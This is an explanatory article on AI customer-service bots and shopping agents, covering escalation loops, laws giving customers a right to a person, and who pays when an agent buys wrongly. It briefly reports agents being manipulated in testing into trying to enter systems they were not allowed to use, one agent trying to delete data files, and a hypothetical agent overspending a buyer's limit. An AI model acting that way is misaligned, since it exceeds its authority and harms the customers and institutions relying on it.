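New York City has proposed making businesses keep some of these figures. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, businesses would have to count the conversations their systems resolved without a transfer, and the conversations with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would expose some of the false successes. The article objects that the records would show whether a customer reached a person, but not whether that person corrected the charge.

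### Handoffs that lead to another bot

tianpan.co's *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent* describes an unnamed company whose agent had a tool called `escalate_to_human`. The tool opened a ticket in the support team's queue, which people had staffed when the engineers designed it. The support team later added a triage agent to keep up with demand. That agent passed difficult tickets to a specialist agent, and when the specialist agent was unsure, it called `escalate_to_human`. Six months after launch, an audit found that no person had touched any of the sampled cases.

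The story has no names or figures, so it can't show how common such loops are. The mechanism is plausible, though, because every part worked as its team intended. The first agent only received confirmation that a ticket existed, and that confirmation is the same whether a person, a bot or nobody opens the ticket.

The essay proposes measuring the human-touch rate, the share of escalations in which a person took at least one logged action before the case closed. This measure would have exposed the loop immediately. It is a minimum standard, since an employee could meet it by opening each ticket and closing it unread. A company could test the escalation path more thoroughly by sending a few trial cases through it each week and checking the results.

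A loop can also form between two companies. In *When Both Sides of the Ticket Are Bots*, Pan imagines a customer's agent disputing an invoice with a supplier's support agent. The conversation ends after eleven messages with nothing resolved and no person alerted. Many support systems call a person when they detect signs of anger or repeated questions, but an agent doesn't get angry and tends to rephrase its questions.

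If the bicycle buyer leaves the refund to her agent, it could keep requesting $620 all week while the shop's bot keeps replying with the returns policy. Pan recommends a limit on the number of messages, after which both companies must bring in a person. He would let the bots settle small, reversible refunds themselves, require a person's approval for larger concessions, and keep the bots out of anything involving alleged harm. A claim that a bent wheel threw the buyer off would fall in the last group.

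### What a handoff record should contain

For each handoff, Pan wants the conversation history, a summary of what the agent tried, and the customer's identity, service tier and desired outcome. A handoff during a purchase needs a few more details.

| What the record contains | In the case of the bent wheel |
|---|---|
| The outcome the buyer wants | A $620 refund, with the shop paying for the return |
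| The original evidence | The signed order, the delivery date and her photographs |
| What the software has tried | The chatbot offered $40 and she refused it |
| Why it stopped | The refund is above the chatbot's limit |
| Who has the case now, and until when | The returns desk, until noon tomorrow |

The evidence should be separate from the chatbot's summary. If the chatbot describes the wheel as "cosmetic damage", a support worker who reads only the summary will probably repeat the mistake. The buyer should also get a copy with the time of her request, so that she doesn't have to start again if the shop loses the case.

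### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the chatbot to improve profit by $40 million.

Fifteen months later, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Fortune (2025) reports that he was recruiting so that customers could always talk to a person. The recruits would work from home in what he called "an Uber-type of setup". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he hoped the new workers would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents Klarna was still using. So Klarna had never completely stopped offering human service,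 even while it advertised the chatbot.

Klarna disputes that it reversed course. A spokesperson quoted in Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work* called the pilot a small test to complement its AI. Siemiatkowski told Customer Experience Dive that nobody at Klarna had lost their job and that the company had only stopped using outsourced agents. But Klarna still had a few thousand outsourced agents in May 2025, which seems to contradict him unless he meant that it used fewer.

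Later developments fit the company's description better than they fit the headlines about rehiring. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still lists Klarna among the companies rehiring people. But Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna said its chatbot did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700. Klarna has kept automating while promising a person to customers who want one. In November 2026 it opened a waitlist for an assistant that finds and buys products for the user (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Being able to reach a person will matter more to customers if that assistant buys the wrong product than it did when they had questions about payment dates.

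Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more clearly. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 call centre jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased and managers had to schedule overtime, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’* (2025). The Finance Sector Union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and on 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts.

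The bank said in a statement carried by the Cootamundra Herald that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it had apologised to the employees. Investing.com's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) adds that the employees could choose to stay or take voluntary redundancy. The bank blamed its assessment rather than the bot, and the rise in calls may have had other causes. Still, the figures show the risk of dismissing staff on the basis of a forecast.

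This forecast was corrected within weeks only because a union and a tribunal intervened. Customers who can't get through have no similar organisation to act for them, and when a company has a target for deflecting enquiries from staff, their silence looks like success.

### Where the law gives people a right to a person

Several laws now require companies to make a person available or provide a means of human oversight, but most cover decisions about people, such as refusing a loan, rather than purchases.

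| Rule | What brings a person in | Does it cover the bicycle order? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Normally no |
| EU rules on financial services sold at a distance | The consumer asks for a person instead of an online tool | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems must build in human oversight | No |
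| Spain's customer service law | The customer asks | Yes, if the seller is large enough |
| California's AB 1609 | The customer asks | Yes, from January 2027, if the seller is large enough |
| New York City's proposed rule | The customer asks | Yes, if the city adopts it |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

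The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A refused refund for a wheel would rarely be serious enough for the article to apply. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the article if lenders rely on it heavily. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could automate a decision needed for a contract even where a person could have made it.

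The rules on distance sales of financial services in Directive 2023/2673 have applied since 19 June 2026. A consumer dealing with an online tool such as a chatbot can ask for a person before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The person must use the same language as the information provided before the contract. A separate EU directive on loans gives borrowers a similar right when software helps assess whether they can repay.

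The distance-selling directive also helps shoppers, though it doesn't give them access to a person. Online sellers must now provide a clearly labelled function for withdrawing from a contract during the withdrawal period, usually 14 days. A European buyer who changes her mind about the bicycle can use it without giving a reason. This is more useful than a conversation for a simple cancellation, but it won't resolve a dispute, such as one over who bent the wheel.

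Spain's Law 10/2025, published in December 2025, covers shopping directly. It applies to providers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications, and to large companies in other sectors. These companies can't rely on automated answering alone, and must connect customers to a person if they ask for one. The law sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Companies were given a year to adapt, which ends this month.

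### California's law and the American proposals

California Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced AB 1609 in January 2026. A district of the Communications Workers of America sponsored the bill, according to his office's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026). The union represents call centre staff, so it has an interest in their jobs as well as in customers. The governor signed the bill on 28 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

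The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, they must give customers a simple way to ask for a person. The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep later holds under 15 minutes each and the total wait under an hour. Fines reach $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but only public prosecutors can sue.

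Business groups asked that the duty apply only if the chatbot was "unable to address the customer's concerns". That would have been exception-based escalation, and the company's software would presumably have judged whether it had failed. Under the final text, the customer's request is enough to trigger the duty.

The law has gaps that matter for purchases made by agents. It defines a customer as a natural person and doesn't address requests that software makes on her behalf, so the buyer may have to ask for a person herself. Its definition of services excludes those with a free option and a paid upgrade. Many AI assistants are sold this way, so the company that runs the buyer's agent may not have to let her reach a person, even if the merchant does. The law doesn't require the employee who answers to have the authority to grant a refund. It also doesn't cover a local bicycle shop, whose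 revenue is far below the threshold.

New York City's proposal, announced on 20 October 2026, would require businesses to disclose when customer service is automated and to offer a person instead. The consumer protection commissioner, Samuel Levine, says companies have "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and block refunds (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). A business that gave customers no way to reach a person would be presumed to be acting deceptively unless it showed otherwise. The proposal isn't law yet, and public comments close in December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

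State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), though only some concern customer service. Congress has moved more slowly. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would let callers ask for a transfer to a person in the United States. In August 2026, *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) still contrasted the states' laws with the federal government's failure to act.

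### The duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the overseer rather than the customer. Makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The list of high-risk systems includes those that assess creditworthiness, decide eligibility for public benefits, price life and health insurance, or triage emergency patients, but not ordinary shopping agents.

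These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit. Even when they apply, Article 14 won't give a rejected borrower a way to contact the bank's overseer, however good that overseer is, so the borrower also needs a right such as the one in GDPR Article 22.

The White House had already asked for both kinds of human involvement in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022. Under the last of its five principles, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a person where appropriate, which resembles a standing route. They should also have access to "a person who can quickly consider and remedy problems" when the system fails, makes an error, or produces a decision they want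 to contest, which includes escalation on failure. The Blueprint was never binding, but later bills have partly followed the way it framed the demand for a person.

### When people can't go elsewhere

If a bicycle shop never answers, the buyer can warn her friends and use another shop next time, so the shop has some reason to answer. Someone applying for unemployment benefits has only one office to deal with, and it loses no business by ignoring her. A borrower can try another lender, but that lender may use the same credit file with the same error. A patient in pain may have no time to find another hospital.

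Unusual cases are also more common than designers tend to expect. Suppose a benefits form has 20 questions, and each one suits 98% of applicants. If problems with one question are independent of problems with the others, 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of applicants fit the whole form. The other third have something to explain, such as shared custody or a job that ended halfway through the month.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse people of fraud without human review. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of these cases and found that 93% involved no fraud. By then, it had taken tax refunds and wages from people who had done nothing wrong. The Blueprint gives a health care example in which software kept a patient from getting pain medication because it had confused her records with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors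 she reached were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

chuycepeda's *The Agentic Gov Protocol* proposes letting agents deal with government on citizens' behalf. A citizen would sign a credential allowing an agent to complete one procedure, such as a tax return, by a set date. The government's system would check the credential cryptographically, with "no human review needed for the authorization check". Omitting human review is reasonable at this step, since a clerk would add little to a signature check. But the signature proves only that the citizen authorized the agent, not that she qualifies for a benefit, and faster filing will also bring mistaken refusals sooner.

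California's legislators knew about these risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), warned that endless chatbot loops are especially harmful in matters of legal rights, disputed debts and health care. Yet the enacted law exempts credit bureaus and hospitals' communications about care, billing and insurance, and it doesn't cover government offices. It guarantees that a large retailer's customer can reach a person about a late bicycle, but gives a patient no such guarantee about a mistaken hospital bill. Other laws may help in the cases it leaves out, but the need for a person is greater in those cases than in retail.

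### Whether a guaranteed person makes everyone pay

CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed AB 1609 in a June letter joined by banks, insurers and technology groups. It argued that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times and that customers would pay for it. It also argued that time limits could push employees to rush and stop companies from putting urgent calls about fraud or safety ahead of routine ones. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) had raised similar concerns about the March draft, which required a connection within five minutes.

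CalChamber gives no cost estimate, but Pan's example allows a rough one. Suppose the 500 daily requests arrive at random over ten hours and each takes ten minutes. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to estimate waiting times, gives an average wait of about 11 minutes with nine people on duty and about 3 minutes with ten. At $20 an hour, ten people cost $2,000 a day, or 20 cents for each of the 10,000 conversations. Overheads would add to this, but the cost is small compared with the price of a $620 bicycle.

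The objection about peaks is stronger. If requests rise by 20% on a busy day, all ten people are always busy and the queue keeps growing. The queue would also grow if the law made it easier to ask for a person and customers with simple questions began doing so. A buyer who wants a tracking number would then delay somebody whose card has been stolen.

The final version of AB 1609 addresses part of this. A business can offer an appointment within one business day instead of an immediate connection, so it can take a call about a stolen card now and schedule one about a bent wheel for the next morning. Legislators also accepted CalChamber's request to excuse failures caused by outages and power cuts. A chatbot can still answer first, as long as the customer can leave it whenever they want.

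Small companies would find a 15-minute guarantee much harder to meet. If one employee handles all the calls and each takes ten minutes, she must be free for at least 40% of the day to keep the average wait under 15 minutes. It is therefore sensible to exempt companies below a revenue threshold, even though this leaves their customers without that legal right. A local shop could instead publish the hours when someone answers the phone and return missed calls the next day.

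## Who bears the loss when an agent buys wrongly

If the shop answers the phone but refuses a refund, the buyer has to recover her $620 from somebody else or accept the loss. She will usually try her bank first, which has to apply rules that assume a person made the purchase to one made by an agent. These disputes can already arise. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were buying from independent merchants across Europe on cardholders' behalf.

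Three versions of the bicycle order show what the rules settle and what they leave open. In the first, the agent puts a bicycle with a 58 cm frame in the basket and the buyer approves it without noticing the size. In the second, she sets a limit of $650 and the agent spends $780. In the third, the agent obeys every limit and buys a $620 bicycle listed as "medium", which doesn't fit her.

### Authority under US law

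In the United States, Regulation E (debit cards and bank transfers) and Regulation Z (credit cards) limit a consumer's loss when somebody uses her account without authority. Neither mentions AI agents. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which interprets both regulations, had published no guidance on agents by November 2026, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants.

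The limits don't help the buyer who approved the 58 cm frame, because she authorised the payment herself. Credit card law also lets her dispute goods that didn't arrive as agreed, but the shop delivered what the order listed, so she depends on its returns policy.

The $780 purchase is harder. Under the CFPB's official reading of Regulation E, a consumer who gives her card or code to someone such as a relative or co-worker is liable for everything that person spends, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. If an agent counts as such a person, the buyer loses the full $780. If it doesn't, and the payment is unauthorised, she loses at most $50 if she reports it within two business days, or at most $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days of her statement.

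When an agent buys wrongly with a credit card, the cardholder's loss is capped at $50, but only if the agent had no actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that she gave it permission. Storing her card with the agent might be enough, but regulators haven't said whether it is.

Under both regulations, a payment is unauthorised only if the consumer got no benefit from it. A buyer who rides the $780 bicycle to work would therefore have a weaker claim than one who sends it back.

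Under the CFPB's reading, a buyer who withdraws her permission in the agent's app but doesn't tell her bank might remain liable for whatever the agent buys next. A well-designed cancel button would notify both the agent and the bank.

The buyer of the "medium" bicycle probably bears the loss, because the agent had permission to buy a bicycle under $650 and did so. Foveal Risk Advisory's *Response to Consultation*, a consultancy's July 2026 submission to an international financial body, argues that giving an agent general spending authority differs from authorising a particular transaction. The distinction is sensible, but US rules don't yet specify its consequences for purchases made by an agent.

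### Strong customer authentication in Europe

Under the EU's current payment law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the form she agreed with her bank. For online payments, strong customer authentication ties her approval to a specific amount and payee. She must be able to see both, but the bank doesn't have to show her the goods. For the 58 cm frame, the prompt might correctly show €620 and the name of the shop.

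The European right to withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days matters more here. It usually covers both the 58 cm frame and the "medium" bicycle, although the buyer may have to pay the return postage.

If a payment is unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it. The payer loses at most €50 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If her bank didn't require strong authentication, she loses nothing unless she committed fraud. The bank then bears the loss, or recovers it from the merchant's side if that side didn't support the check. European banks and shops therefore have a direct financial reason to show the buyer an authentication prompt.

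Whether the overspend counts as unauthorised depends largely on where the buyer set her limit. If her bank agreed to enforce it, she can argue that she never consented to a larger payment. If she only typed it into a chat window, the payment looked properly approved to the bank, and her complaint is against the company that runs the agent.

An absent buyer can't answer a prompt. Under existing practice, she can authenticate once, when she gives a merchant a mandate, and the merchant then initiates the later charges. If the mandate left the amount open and a charge is higher than she could reasonably have expected, she has eight weeks to ask her bank for a refund. This works for a subscription with one company but fits less well when the buyer's own agent chooses where and when to buy. It is unsettled whether the merchant or the buyer initiates such a payment, and if the buyer does, she would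 normally have to authenticate again.

British banks already enforce limits of this kind on some transfers. King Yew C, in *Response to Consultation*, describes variable recurring payments, in which an account holder authenticates once and sets a maximum per payment, a budget for each period and an optional end date. The bank refuses any payment outside those terms, so the $780 payment would fail. King founded a company with a commercial interest in such controls, but the payment system he describes is regulated and predates the company. The UK Treasury has also asked whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for agents. Its consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not responded by mid-November.

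A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2. Foveal Risk Advisory dates the final political agreement to April 2026 and expects a transition of roughly 21 months after publication, so the new rules are unlikely to apply before 2028. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal kept strong authentication and required it when a payer sets up a mandate online for later charges. It also gave those charges the same refund rights as direct debits, but it didn't deal with AI agents.

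The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. As Chargeflow describes it, the Act would let a consumer choose whether her agent must ask her before every contract, only before contracts that meet criteria such as a price, or never. Even if she chose "never", the agent's provider would need her confirmation whenever it had a conflict of interest, such as being paid by the shop. She would keep her consumer rights under every setting. However, the proposal, which Parliament and the member states can still change, leaves the validity of the contract to national law.

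### What the card networks have decided

FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm article, argues that the most important rules for agents may already exist in the card networks' operating regulations. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. The 24 October edition makes the cardholder responsible for any action her agent's provider takes. On its own, that rule would make the buyer pay for all three bicycles.

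But Visa's rules are contracts among companies in its network, and they can't override a legal right such as Regulation Z's $50 limit. The same section requires an agent to use only the criteria the cardholder defined. A provider whose agent spent $780 has therefore broken Visa's rules, and Visa may disqualify it. The section doesn't give the buyer a procedure for recovering the extra $130.

Neither Visa nor Mastercard has created a separate dispute process for agent purchases. Banks sort disputes by standard reason codes, and TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, a company newsletter, notes that no code means "the agent interpreted my intent and got it wrong". A dispute over the "medium" bicycle falls between "not as described" and ordinary regret.

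The table gives the likely result in each case, before any claim against the agent's provider.

| Rules | Buyer approved the 58 cm frame | Agent spent $780 against a $650 limit | "Medium" bicycle within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Buyer pays | Unsettled: buyer pays everything, or usually no more than $50 to $500 | Buyer probably pays |
| US credit card | Buyer pays | Unsettled: depends on apparent authority | Buyer probably pays |
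| EU law | Buyer can usually return it | Bank probably refunds if it had agreed to enforce the limit; otherwise unsettled | Buyer can usually return it |
| Visa's rules | Buyer is responsible | Buyer is responsible, subject to national law | Buyer is responsible, and no dispute code fits |

### Who gains from a click

A merchant often wants the buyer to authenticate because, under the card networks' usual rules, the card issuer rather than the merchant bears the loss from fraud after a successful 3-D Secure check. This protects the merchant if a thief used the card, but doesn't settle a complaint about the frame size. A recorded approval helps with that complaint too, because it is evidence that the buyer accepted the order.

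The company that runs the agent has less reason to ask the buyer to confirm, because none of the payment rules above clearly makes it pay for an unwanted bicycle. If a rule makes the buyer responsible for whatever her agent does, the seller also has less need for her confirmation.

Target has already written such a rule. Massar reports in *Agentic Protocol Fragility* that since March 2026 the retailer's terms have treated purchases by a customer's agent as "transactions authorized by you". The terms add that Target doesn't guarantee that other companies' AI tools will act as the customer intends. Massar, who founded a company that builds infrastructure for agent purchases, thinks Target was filling a gap left by the protocols. The terms favour Target, but customers' legal rights may limit how far the terms apply.

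The law and the networks therefore give designers different incentives. PSD2 makes banks pay when they skip authentication, which favours prompting the buyer. Visa's statement on responsibility and Target's terms hold the buyer responsible whether or not she is prompted, although Visa still requires her consent and an identity check before the agent acts on her instructions.

### What a signature proves

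AP2's signed mandates are stronger evidence than a line in a merchant's log. In a dispute, somebody checks the signatures, recomputes the code that links the mandate to the merchant's order, and compares both with the receipts. If everything matches, AP2 treats the contents as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

For the 58 cm frame, the record would show that the order contained that item at that price when the buyer's key signed it, and that nobody altered it afterwards. It wouldn't show that she noticed the size, understood it, or had ever asked for it. It could also help her if the agent had labelled the item "54 cm", because the signed text would then contradict the shop's item number.

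AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign for the buyer. When the provider signs, the signature proves only that the provider says she approved the purchase, and her complaint may be against that same provider.

For the "medium" bicycle, the useful evidence is a record of what happened before the order. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* describes an agent that books the wrong flight while obeying the rule "under $500 at travel merchants". To resolve the dispute, a bank would need the customer's original request, the agent's interpretation of it and the agent's reason for choosing that flight. Dispute systems don't yet collect this information.

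The evidence may also have disappeared. Massar imagines a chargeback a couple of months after a purchase. By then, another company has bought the agent's developer and shut the agent down, and the record of what the buyer asked for is lost. He was writing about the first version of AP2, but version 0.2 still leaves storage and retrieval outside its scope. Visa requires the order confirmation to remain available for at least 120 days. That is long enough for most American billing disputes, but PSD2 gives a payer up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment.

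### The company behind the software

The buyer can also make a claim against the company whose software misled her. The best-known ruling on this is from February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

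Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The ruling came from a small claims body and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a seller's chatbot that gave false information, not a buyer's agent that spent money. It would help the bicycle buyer if the shop's chatbot had told her that "medium" meant 54 cm, but it would help her less against the company that runs her agent, whose terms may warn her that the agent makes mistakes. Amazon's 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity concerns whether a shopping agent may enter customers' Amazon accounts, not who pays for a wrong order.

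US regulators seem to agree with the tribunal's principle but don't plan to write it into a new rule. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned companies in September 2026 against using agents to avoid blame. He also said this was not the time for new laws on AI agents.

### Whether approval only moves the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Critics of approval buttons can argue that the buttons put buyers in this position, because a buyer who sees only a total and an item number before tapping is held responsible if the purchase is wrong.

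As a rough illustration, suppose one order in 50 is wrong, each wrong order costs $620, and the platform has to pay unless the buyer approved the order. Without an approval button, the platform expects to lose $12.40 per order. If buyers catch 13.6% of the errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, a button prevents $1.69 of that loss and moves the other $10.71 to the buyer. Shoppers spending their own money may catch more errors than the testers, but the platform saves the full $12.40 however many they catch, so it gains nothing from a clearer approval screen.

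Without a confirmation button, the buyer has no chance to refuse the final order. Removing the button would not necessarily make anyone else pay for a wrong purchase, because Target's terms and Visa's rule hold her responsible even for purchases she never saw.

Both arguments are right. The objection is only to letting a click decide who pays, so the system can still ask the buyer. EU legislators have already separated approval from liability for some scams. The Commission's 2023 proposal would make banks refund many customers who approved a payment because a fraudster impersonated the bank, even though the authentication worked.

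A similar rule for agents could hold the buyer to the facts from the shop's records that the screen clearly showed her. The agent's provider would pay for errors that the screen hid or mislabelled. The buyer would bear the loss if the screen flagged the wrong frame size and she approved the order anyway, but the provider would bear it if the screen showed only an item number. This would give providers a reason to improve the screen, which they mostly lack under the present rules.

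### The Financial Stability Board's controls

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The June 2026 consultation text of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggests several controls on agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds. These include audit trails and, above a certain value, approval by a human or by two parties. Another is to restrict agents' direct access to payment systems, "requiring human intermediation for execution".

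King Yew C's response describes the controls as restricting direct access "with human intermediation for execution". That is accurate for this measure, but the FSB lists it among "some steps" that institutions take and doesn't require a person in every payment. The FSB also describes looser arrangements, such as people setting an agent's boundaries and managing its overall impact. It considers real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as the use of agents grows.

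The FSB also wants overseers to have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It suggests looking for empty approvals by investigating cases where people repeatedly approve an agent's recommendations without changes. The same check would be useful for the bicycle buyer's approval button, since she has the authority to refuse but often lacks the information.

The final version of DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), released on 15 October, contains 12 voluntary practices and more material on agents. In one case study, testers at a large life insurer manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they weren't allowed to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. This supports having a bank test agents before they can access payment systems, but the practices are for financial institutions and don't bind shops or the makers of shopping assistants.

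They also don't allocate losses. Foveal Risk Advisory complained that the June text treats human oversight as a bank's internal control and doesn't specify who pays when an agent makes a payment the consumer didn't authorise. It asked for records that would show what the consumer had authorised, and for regulators and card networks to work out liability together.

The controls matter most where nobody can reverse a payment. Tokenization Systems' *Response to Consultation* says that the dominant settlement scheme for agents' payments offers no chargeback. Under such a scheme, all three bicycle buyers would have to persuade the seller to refund them or sue.

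King also describes a failure that can happen even when the agent makes no mistake. The agent sends a payment, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the agent sends the payment again. He proposes that each instruction carry a unique key, so that the receiving system recognises the repeat and returns the first result without paying twice. Many payment companies already support this. He also wants every agent's authority to expire unless a person renews it. An expiry date stops the agent even if the buyer has forgotten it is running, whereas an off switch works only if somebody notices a problem.
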